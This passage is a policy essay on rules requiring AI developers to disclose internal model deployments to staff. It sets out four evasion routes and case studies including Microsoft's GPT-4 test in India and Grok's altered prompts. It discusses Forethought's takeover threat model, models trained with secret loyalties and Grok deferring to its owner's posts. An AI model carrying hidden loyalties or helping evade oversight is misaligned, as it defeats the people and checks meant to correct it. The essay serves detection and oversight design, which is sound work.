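# Shadow teams and off-books AI deployments: how executives could evade internal disclosure rules, and how to make evasion detectable

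## What a staff disclosure rule is and why executives are the hard case

A staff disclosure rule is a binding requirement, from law, contract or company charter, that an AI developer tell its own employees which models it uses internally, for what and under what instructions. The rule would apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It addresses the worry that one or two people at the top of such a company could use its strongest models for private ends while almost no one else there knew. An off-books deployment is a model in use that the company should have disclosed but did not. A shadow team is a small group working for an executive on a project hidden from the staff or overseers entitled to know of it. As of December 2026, no developer appears to be under such a rule, so how executives might evade one is still a design question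 about what the company would have to write down and who could notice a gap.

### From a trained model to a model at work

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or alter it. Running it to produce outputs is called inference. Every answer and every line of code the model writes requires inference, which occupies chips while it runs.

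After a model's initial training, a developer can change how it behaves without changing its name. The developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to produce new weights that behave differently. The developer can also write a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request. Two employees may therefore use what looks like the same model and get different behaviour, because one of them has a fine-tuned copy or a different system prompt.

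The developer also decides how much the model will refuse. Publicly sold models refuse a range of dangerous requests, but staff inside the company often work with "helpful-only" versions, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes as systems designed to comply with any request. The company knows its users and controls the environment, so it accepts weaker safeguards in return for better performance. A tester measuring what a model could do for an attacker also learns little if the model refuses. The existence of a version without refusals is therefore not a sign of misuse by itself, and a rule that treated it as one would give its reviewers too many false alarms.

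Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* restricts the term to systems available only within the company, which suits a study of unreleased models. A disclosure rule also needs to cover internal use of models that outsiders can use. Otherwise, the rule would not apply when an executive runs a publicly sold model on a private project with private instructions.

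### What staff would learn, and what they could do about it

Under a disclosure rule, the company would keep a deployment inventory, a register of every model in use with its version, instructions, users, purpose and computing limit. For example, an entry might record that forty people in a chip-design group use a certain version of the coding model to write test software, with the system prompt attached and a limit of 200 chips. An engineer who maintains the servers can compare that entry with what she sees at work. Entries should include the instructions because, without them, a model told to put one manager's interests ahead of the company's could look like an ordinary office assistant.

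Telling staff matters because employees who know of a misuse can refuse to take part, resign, or report it. Refusing hinders the project only while it needs that employee. Resigning costs the employee a salary and leaves one fewer witness inside the company. Reporting requires a channel that the executive concerned does not control, and some protection afterwards. In a 2024 open letter, "Right to Warn", staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an anonymous way to report concerns to companies, regulators or independent organisations, and for an end to retaliation. TechRepublic reported that all the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The letter followed reports alleging that departing OpenAI staff could lose vested equity if they broke non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was "embarrassed" by the provision and that the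 company would change it.

An engineer who has never heard of a deployment cannot report it, even with a right to warn and a good hotline. A disclosure rule would give staff the knowledge they need to use that right.

A staff disclosure rule increases the risk of leaks. The more people who read a register of a company's most sensitive work, the more likely it is that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service will read it too. Companies therefore have legitimate reasons to keep some work secret, but employees who are shut out of a project may be unable to tell whether its secrecy is legitimate. This accounts for much of the difficulty in drafting such a rule.

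### The Forethought argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for worrying about the people in charge. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and it uses "coup" to mean a seizure of state power by a small group or a single person. The paper argues that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do these people's jobs would make their consent unnecessary.

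Three things could then raise the danger. Leaders might replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to them. They might have a secret loyalty trained into a model, so that it serves one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Or they might keep the most capable systems to themselves. These dangers reinforce one another. A chief executive with sole access to models that are good at AI research could have them, instead of engineers who might notice, build a secret loyalty into the next generation. That generation could do the same to its successors, until compromised systems reached a government or an army.

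Exclusive access matters most for a disclosure rule because it requires no exotic technique. As models grow more dangerous, companies will probably restrict who may use them. Forethought expects that these limits may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, citing reasons such as productivity or legal liability. Senior executives also influence how the company allocates computing power and can direct more of it to their own projects. They may even be able to conceal how capable the models have become. Forethought concludes that insiders, above all senior executives, are the most significant security threat, and that safeguards, including controls on the model weights, must work against them.

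Part of Forethought's remedy is for developers to share what their models can do, what behaviour they trained the models towards, and "who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute". Ideally all this would be public. Where publication would endanger national security, enable misuse or expose intellectual property, Forethought still considers it essential that several trusted groups receive the information. The first group it lists is "a significant number of employees", followed by government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. Forethought also wants auditors to have enough access to verify what the company shares, and whistleblowers to be protected in case the other measures fail.

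They don't specify how many employees count as significant or who picks them. The second omission is more serious, because two hundred readers whom the chief executive chose and can remove are a weaker check than fifty whom the executive can neither choose nor remove.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He also thought that, with the AI of the time, a company would find it very hard to get away with giving a model a secret loyalty. Records of the training data exist, employees probe models with their own tools, and someone could examine stored weights years later with better methods. These checks lower the estimate of present danger, and they work because people other than the executive hold the evidence.

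There is a case for disclosure even without the risk of a coup. Forethought proposes, in an appendix, that AI in private companies should not help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. To outmanoeuvre a board, an executive would need only an unreleased model somewhat better than the directors' own advisers and a way to keep the directors from hearing about it. This would not take a robot army or a superhuman system, so it is a much smaller step from present conditions than a coup. The same inventory would reveal it.

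One objection is that a leader bent on misuse would abolish the rule first. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but replies that removing transparency would hurt other powerful people, who could resist, and that many would-be abusers are opportunists who act only if an easy chance arises. For a company rule, this reply is fairly strong against open repeal, because employees who have read an inventory every month for two years will notice when it stops arriving. It is weaker against quiet evasion, where the inventory still arrives and every entry is true, but one is missing. The rule therefore needs completeness, meaning that nothing that should be listed is absent, and the accuracy of the listed entries does not establish that.

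### Strong models behind closed doors

By late 2026, the gap between the models developers have and the models they sell had become a public issue. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies routinely use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

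*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff and outside researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal for good, and whether to train new ones at all. Some employees fear that executives will choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even at a cost. Six days later, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) cited an essay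 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in reporting that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

None of this is evidence of off-books deployment. The employees in Mills's account complain of haste and misjudgment, and enough of them know about the unreleased models to argue over what to do with them. But if the strongest systems stay inside for longer, or permanently, customers and outside researchers lose their chance to examine them, and the staff become the largest group who could notice misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, already treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour. Monitoring designed to detect a misbehaving model may not catch an executive whose improper instructions the model faithfully carries out.

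No law or published company policy appears to give a frontier developer's staff a right to learn which models the company uses internally, for whom and under what instructions. Statutes in California and New York and the European Union's AI Act cover internal use only in part. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that there is no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models to anyone. The paper focuses mainly on what policymakers need, and it covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, model evaluation and upkeep of the company's core infrastructure. An executive's use of a model for political strategy would not obviously count as a privileged task.

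The closest thing to a staff right is a clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, in force from 8 July. Anthropic commits to sharing its periodic Risk Reports, unredacted, with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August discusses unreleased models, the review before internal deployment and the monitoring of internal use, and it argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Staff who read all of this know much more than the public does. Anthropic (2026) also describes a process, introduced internally in February, for employees to ask informally about possible violations of the policy.

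A Risk Report still falls short of an inventory. It appears every three to six months. It must cover an unreleased model only if the company has determined that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those of models already assessed, so it need not mention a private use of an assessed model. Until July, all regular-clearance staff were to receive the unredacted text. The readership has since shrunk, and its minimum of 200 does not rise as the company grows. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Those are reasonable grounds for restricting access, but an executive with something to hide would give the same ones. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy give the report its final approval.

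### What an executive can do that an engineer cannot

Security teams usually catch insiders by looking for people who exceed their permissions. An engineer who copies model weights without authority sets off an alarm, or at least leaves an access record that matches no approval. But an executive can approve the copying, so a reviewer who checks permissions finds nothing wrong. Auditors call this management override, the use of executive authority to bypass controls that bind everyone else.

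Besides granting access to a model, executives can set up a company, or have a friend set one up, and sign a contract that lets it use the model. They can move five trusted people out of their departments and tell their former managers that the work is confidential. Most importantly, executives can often decide what counts as confidential. That power is hard to question at a frontier developer, because there are many legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as unreleased products, acquisitions and unpatched security flaws, and employees get used to not asking.

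In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that once AI can automate AI research, developers will probably need controls that stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from circumventing the internal usage policy. It does not commit to meeting those recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for that stage includes an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to analyse them for concerning behaviour by insiders, among other things. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said he thought there were few effective checks in practice on the chief executives of AI companies.

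Executives do have one weakness, which is that they seldom do the work themselves. Somebody schedules the chips, pays the supplier, administers the accounts and notices that a colleague has changed desks. As AI takes over more of these jobs the number of witnesses will fall, but the work still uses machines, electricity and money, and other people keep records of all three for reasons that have nothing to do with disclosure. Evasion can take four main routes, and each leaves something out of the inventory and something behind elsewhere:

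1. A separate entity runs the model, so the developer's inventory has no line for the use, though a contract, an invoice or a transfer of weights or access connects the two organisations.
2. A small team works on a project missing from the inventory, while payroll, reporting lines and computing allocations still show people and machines occupied with something.
3. A side fine-tune, a privately retrained variant of a model, runs where the inventory shows only the original, but the retraining took chip time and the new weights take up storage.
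4. Unlogged inference leaves no record of requests and answers with those entitled to see it, and the chips that did the work still show up as busy in operating data and power use.

For a sense of scale, suppose a frontier developer, the example lab, has 3,000 staff and 100,000 AI chips in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. A private project using 1% of the chips would fill 125 servers, and a shadow team of fifteen would be 0.5% of the staff.

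## Cases in which internal review at AI companies was bypassed

No public case shows an executive secretly running a frontier model for private ends. In the known cases, which are more ordinary, someone bypassed or may have bypassed a company's review process or an owner with a claim to be told. These cases are still useful to anyone drafting a disclosure rule, because they show how hidden work is discovered without one. So far, it has mostly been discovered through a colleague's remark or because strangers noticed odd behaviour.

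### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and partner, reviewed powerful models with OpenAI through the joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government, which had asked for its AI safety policies, that the process began in 2021. Models above certain capability thresholds had to be reviewed before their first release or any downstream deployment, and Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

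In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine, without the safety board's clearance. According to a summary of their report, Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through review could still be true, because a review can take place after a model's first use. A reader would need both the approval date and the date of first use to see the problem.

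Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors, a separate body from the safety board, about the test. According to the *New Yorker*'s account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning India. As one of them, Tasha McCauley, left the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" there. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that it "just was kind of completely ignored".

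If OpenAI advised against the test, some of its staff must have known about it beforehand. The failure was in getting that information to the directors, and a rule requiring only that staff be informed would not have fixed it. The employee who spoke to McCauley did so on their own initiative, and she could easily have missed them by leaving through another door.

There was also a public complaint about the chatbot, which Fortune (2023) found on Microsoft's support forum. A user in India had posted it on 23 November 2022, about three months before the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published his conversation with the same bot, which called itself Sydney and told him it loved him. A user cannot see which model is answering or whether anyone has approved it, so the complaint became evidence of a skipped review only after people with inside knowledge had talked.

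Microsoft's account has changed. In 2023, Semafor reported the company's explanation that it had been testing the chatbot in India since late 2020, on earlier models. Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft later denied the GPT-4 story to the *New York Times* and then confirmed it. The 2023 explanation may have been accurate but incomplete, since a two-year test can begin with one model and continue with another under the same product name. This is a good reason for an inventory to list each model version separately, because an entry such as "chatbot test, India, since 2020" would have remained accurate after GPT-4 replaced the earlier model.

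Comparing Microsoft's log of which model version was answering Bing users with the safety board's list of approvals would have exposed the test within days. No OpenAI director appears to have been able to make that comparison. Microsoft ran the test in its own product, so a register kept only by OpenAI might have missed it. Any rule therefore has to address whether it covers partner companies.

### The approvals that were not there

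The directors also received wrong information about GPT-4's features. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey describes this in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book on Altman. According to a summary of an excerpt, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later found that it had approved only one. The discrepancy didn't depend on how anyone interpreted an ambiguous policy, but a director had to check Altman's claim against the record to find it.

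A similar dispute arose over the later GPT-4 Turbo. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, which goes through Hagey's findings, says that Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go before the safety board. The company's head lawyer denied saying so. Mowshowitz thinks skipping the review was "not crazy" in itself but objects to the alleged lie about the lawyer's opinion.

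Murati repeated the allegation under oath in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that lawyers asked her in a video deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth when he said this, and she answered no. Had OpenAI required a signed legal opinion for every exemption, she could have asked to see it. A register that lists only approvals doesn't distinguish a model that a lawyer exempted from one that nobody submitted. Exemptions therefore need their own entries, with a name and a document attached.

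The directors had no such register and relied on what senior colleagues gave them. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the directors, collected dozens of examples of what he regarded as Altman's deceptions, largely backed by screenshots from Murati's office chat. When the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they felt unable to explain why, partly because doing so would have revealed that Murati was the source. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Such a register might not have changed that outcome, but it would have given the directors something to cite in public without exposing a witness.

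The investigation that followed did not produce a public report. Altman told the *New Yorker* he believed that every director who joined after his return had been briefed orally on the investigation, but a person with direct knowledge, whom the magazine did not name, called that a lie. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, but they could if the investigators had put their findings in writing and recorded who received a copy.

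### What the trial settled

Much of the recent testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said in a video deposition that she and the other directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified the same day. *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), a Shopifreaks news digest, reports that she cited the India test as a case of Microsoft deploying GPT-4 before the safety board had evaluated it. The Mendocino Voice's longer report of her testimony doesn't mention India, so the digest is weak evidence for that detail.

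Musk's lawyer also asked David Schizer about the GPT-4 Turbo allegation. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, appeared as a paid expert on nonprofit governance. The lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was answering a hypothetical, his answer is not evidence that the conduct occurred.

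Altman rejected the attack on his character. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said on the stand, as reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. His accusers' testimony also calls for caution, because Musk owns a competing AI company and Murati now runs another. Those interests do not make the testimony false, and Murati gave hers under threat of perjury. The evidence on the India test itself is firmer, because Microsoft confirmed it against its own interest.

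Tabios (2026) reported on 19 May, in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, that the jury had rejected Musk's suit. The case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not decide who knew about India or what Altman told Murati, and it is not evidence for or against Altman on either point.

### The trading team at DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and still leads the AI laboratory DeepMind, once assembled a team of about 20 researchers there to work on financial trading. Sebastian Mallaby describes the team in *The Infinity Machine*, his book on Hassabis, published in March 2026 and excerpted in the magazine *Colossus*. Accounts differ on how much Google, which has owned DeepMind since 2014, knew about the team and on why the work ended.

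Whether this was a shadow team depends on what Google knew, which is disputed. If the responsible people at Google knew, the twenty-person team was the kind of confidential project that large companies routinely run, hidden only from competitors and curious colleagues. If they did not know, it was a shadow team, because a parent company is entitled to know that its subsidiary is preparing to trade. A third possibility, probably common in large companies, is that one senior person at the parent heard about the work in conversation, took it for a small experiment, and told no one else. In that case, one side could truthfully say years later that Google knew, and the other that it did not.

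Accounts conflict about why the work ended, so designers should not yet count this case as a success for existing controls. The ending would be evidence that oversight worked, if slowly, if the parent company found the project and stopped it, but not if the project's own members dropped it because the results were poor or the researchers were needed elsewhere.

A dated notice to a named officer at Google, stating the team's purpose, headcount and computing budget, would have quickly settled the first question. Without one, an auditor can look at ordinary business records. Twenty researchers appear on a payroll and report to someone. Work on trading strategies needs price data, which firms usually buy, and chips to train models on it. A team that trades with real money also needs a broker and capital, so people outside the company will have records too. From these records, an auditor could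 see that a group of researchers was working on finance and ask who had approved it, though the records wouldn't prove improper intent.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions on the social network X and in its own app. In 2025 xAI twice blamed an employee for changing Grok's system prompt without the proper review.

The first change came to light on 23 February, less than a week after the release of Grok 3. Users who asked the chatbot who spread the most misinformation saw a reference in its displayed reasoning to an instruction to disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading it. Others got Grok to print its system prompt, which contained the instruction. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who then led its engineering, replied on X that an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation,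 that Musk had not been involved, and that the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that xAI deliberately left its prompts visible, and he took the episode as a sign that the system worked.

He had a point, because the openness allowed strangers to find the instruction within days. But the instruction had reached the public product before anyone inside xAI stopped it. An employee could evidently change the live instructions of a chatbot used by millions without anyone else's approval.

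The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began answering unrelated questions on X, including some about baseball, with remarks on claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed the same day because the replies were public and obviously off-topic. The next day, xAI said in a statement that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the modification violated its policy and circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes.

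xAI did not name the person in its statement. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often posted about violence against white farmers there, so many outsiders asked whether the order had come from senior leadership. No public evidence shows that it did, and Babuschkin's denial of Musk's involvement concerned the earlier change. Outsiders cannot check xAI's account, and a company protecting its chief executive could publish the same statement as one let down by a careless employee.

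The prompt's edit history, with the names of the person who made each change and the person who approved it, would distinguish them. It would also have exposed both changes sooner if xAI had used it. A short program can compare the text a model is receiving with the last approved text every few minutes and send an alert when they differ. To work against an executive, both the alert and the history would have to go to people outside the executive's control. Otherwise the executive who ordered the change could also dismiss the alert.

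### Whether xAI's remedies held

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also promised a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems the automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. Grok's prompts were now public, so outsiders had a dated record of changes, which they had lacked in May. They could see that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and that the company removed it once the posts had spread.

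In its apology on 12 July, however, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok liable to echo extremist posts by users. The instructions it identified included lines telling the bot not to be afraid of offending people and to mirror the tone of the post it was answering. xAI did not say that anyone had skipped a review this time, so the July failure does not show that the new check on employees broke down. It does show that such a check is not enough, because a harmful change can pass review or take a route that no one thought to cover. The round-the-clock team did not prevent the failure either.

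The words "upstream code" in the explanation matter for a disclosure rule because what a model receives may be assembled from several places, and a published file is only one of them. The file can be accurate, current and reviewed while other software adds instructions before the text reaches the model. An inventory should therefore record the full text the model receives, captured at the moment of use, and an auditor should compare it with the file.

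Some model behaviour cannot be traced to an instruction in the system prompt. Users of the newly released Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a contested question. Simon Willison, a programmer who examined the case, found nothing in the system prompt that told it to. His best guess was that it did so because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The company said soon afterwards that it had adjusted the prompt to stop this. Reviewers could not have predicted the behaviour even from a complete record of the model's instructions, but anyone who read its searches could see it.

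Prospective customers can also provide a check, but only on models they are thinking of buying. Microsoft was preparing to offer Grok 4 on Azure, its cloud service, and TechStory reports that the July posts caused concern inside the company. Its security teams spent the month red teaming the model, or deliberately attacking it to find faults, and the early findings were reportedly serious enough to delay a public offering.

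### Limits of the evidence

No rule required these companies to tell their staff which AI systems they ran and for whom, so the cases cannot show how well such a rule works or how executives would adapt to one. People take more care over two records when they know somebody will compare them, and nobody involved in these episodes had much reason to take that care.

None of these cases shows a plot to seize power. The India test looks like a rush to get a product out, and the trading team was about finance, however much Google knew about it. The February change to Grok comes closest to what Forethought fears, since it altered a widely used model to protect the reputation of the company's owner, among others. xAI says a subordinate made the change without being asked. If so, it suggests that an executive may not need to give an order, and checking only for orders from the top would miss such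 a change.

The largest limitation is that undiscovered cases are missing. Three known cases suggest a total of three or four if outsiders and colleagues eventually find nine in ten, but about thirty if they find one in ten. We can't tell from the public record which rate is closer to the truth.

The known cases are probably also the easiest to find. Bing's users in India and Grok's users on X saw the outputs themselves, and the trading team had about twenty people who could talk to a biographer. An executive using an internal model with two trusted assistants would have no public users and very few witnesses. The remaining evidence would be computing and power records, which did not reveal any of these cases.

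## Deciding which companies, partners and systems the rule covers

Computing and power records help a reviewer only if the rule covers whoever runs the machines. Suppose the example lab must list every model its 3,000 employees use, and its chief executive licenses a model to a separate company with fifteen employees and its own servers. The lab's inventory omits what those fifteen people do but is still complete, because the rule covers only the lab's own employees. The work stays off the inventory without anyone falsifying a log or asking an engineer to keep quiet.

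The easiest way to avoid a disclosure rule is to keep a deployment outside its definitions, and doing so is legal. A hidden deployment can be exposed if one colleague talks, but an executive whose deployment falls outside the rule can admit to it and correctly say that no notice was required. The drafter therefore has to decide which uses and organisations the rule covers before anyone designs a register.

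### Two definitions of internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper) uses almost the same wording. This definition leaves out staff use of publicly sold models, and a developer could escape it by licensing a model to one friendly company.

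In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues reject the exclusive definition. They count any model that does privileged tasks, such as AI research, whether or not outsiders can use it too. They would call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models", and they expect these would nearly always do privileged tasks and so fall under their definition. That is plausible for a company's flagship model but much less so for a model that someone has fine-tuned on the side to prepare an executive's case against the board.

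Neither definition depends on who uses the model or who benefits, though these facts matter most when the user is an executive. A disclosure rule could start with a broader scope that covers any running of the developer's models, or of models derived from them, except by outside customers on ordinary terms. The exception is unavoidable because no one can list millions of subscribers, and it is fairly safe if it is narrow. An executive who buys the public model privately, at the public price and with the public safeguards, gets only what any customer gets. The exception should end once the buyer receives an unreleased model, a version without refusals, or a price that no unrelated customer could get.

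### Three gaps in the current laws

Kwon and Casper examined four legal frameworks: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate. They found three gaps, to varying degrees, in all of them:

- Scope ambiguity means that it is unclear whether internal use triggers a duty at all.
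- Static compliance means that the law requires checks at set moments, while an internal model may change every week.
- Information asymmetry means that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, because internal use produces none of the customer complaints, press coverage or outside research that follow a release.

Information asymmetry also makes the other gaps harder to close. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator may need facts about a system's training and use to show that the law covers it, but may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown this.

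California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced most of the act with language close to California's, so the two laws now share most of their definitions and gaps.

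California and New York both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which ties their public transparency reports to release. Separate provisions cover internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of that risk, by default every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

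The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper found no definition of "extensively" in either law. The final California text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), doesn't define it, and neither do the definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment signed in March. A company could describe a six-month project with twenty users as limited use, and a regulator would have no numerical threshold for disputing that. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement doesn't cover "extensively". New York's act has a section on rulemaking, which may let its regulator define the term sooner.

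The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out even more misuse by executives. Both states limit it to a foreseeable risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If an executive closely supervises a model while it helps him outmanoeuvre the board, that use meets none of these conditions, and the company could report everything the law requires without mentioning it.

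Both laws also let the company decide when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January and then fine-tunes it daily throughout February. By March the system may be substantially different, though no single change was large enough to report. The regulator receives a summary of the company's assessment without the underlying test results, and neither state can independently verify it. New York does require large developers to register, so its regulator knows which companies to ask, but not which internal models they run.

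European law probably covers internal use more broadly. The AI Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use". The duties for general-purpose models apply once a model is placed on the market. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts some purely internal processes, but models with systemic risk, the class that includes the most capable ones, should always be covered. No one has yet tested this reading, and recitals do not bind as articles do.

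The Code of Practice requires reassessment when a model's capabilities change materially, and the provider judges what is material. Kwon and Casper also conclude that for internal-only systems, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's processes, because the detailed Model Reports are due when a model goes on the market. This seems to conflict with their account of Recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, a Model Report should be due then too. A developer with something to hide would presumably prefer the narrower reading, under which internal use doesn't require a Model Report.

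The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system, so a company that bought or substantially retrained a model would be covered even if it had trained nothing from scratch. The bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, and Kwon and Casper conclude that it could not be enforced against purely internal systems. The bill is somewhat stronger than that, because its daily fine also applies to a developer that refuses to take part in the evaluation programme, even if it deploys nothing. Their practical objection still holds, since the Department of Energy cannot request materials from a company it does not know about. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

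### Subsidiaries, affiliates and an executive's own company

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with another, directly or indirectly, which seems broad enough to include subsidiaries, parents and sister companies. The statute uses the term only to decide whether a developer and its affiliates together exceed $500 million in annual revenue. Affiliate status creates no duty to report how the affiliate uses a model. New York adopted the same definition and revenue test. Neither law settles whether a subsidiary is a "third party", so lawyers could argue that lending it a model is either deployment or internal use.

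The company that receives the model will usually not be a frontier developer itself. Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A small company that receives finished weights and fine-tunes them uses far fewer, even though it now has a frontier model.

New York's original act would have closed part of this gap. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), "deploy" included using a model, except for purposes such as training, evaluation and legal compliance. A developer's duties passed to a buyer only if the developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model, so a licence would not have transferred them. The act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs, if the computing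 cost exceeded $5 million. None of these provisions survives in the definitions that replaced them. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called the governor's proposed amendments a complete rewrite.

The amended New York act requires a privately held developer to list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. These lists identify the developer's owners, but a reviewer looking for an off-books deployment also needs to know what other companies the developer's executives own or run. Many employers already collect that information in annual conflict-of-interest declarations, and a disclosure rule could require them too.

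Drafting errors can affect which companies a rule covers as much as policy choices do. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill text dated 22 July, drops "extensively" and would require developers to describe how they decide whether to use a model internally at all. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend.

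### How accounting rules changed after Enron

Accountants have struggled for decades with companies that are separate on paper. Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, used special-purpose entities, companies set up for a narrow task, to keep debt off its balance sheet. Under the accounting practice of the time, a sponsor could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it and held at-risk equity in it worth at least 3% of its assets. The rest could come from loans, including loans the sponsor guaranteed.

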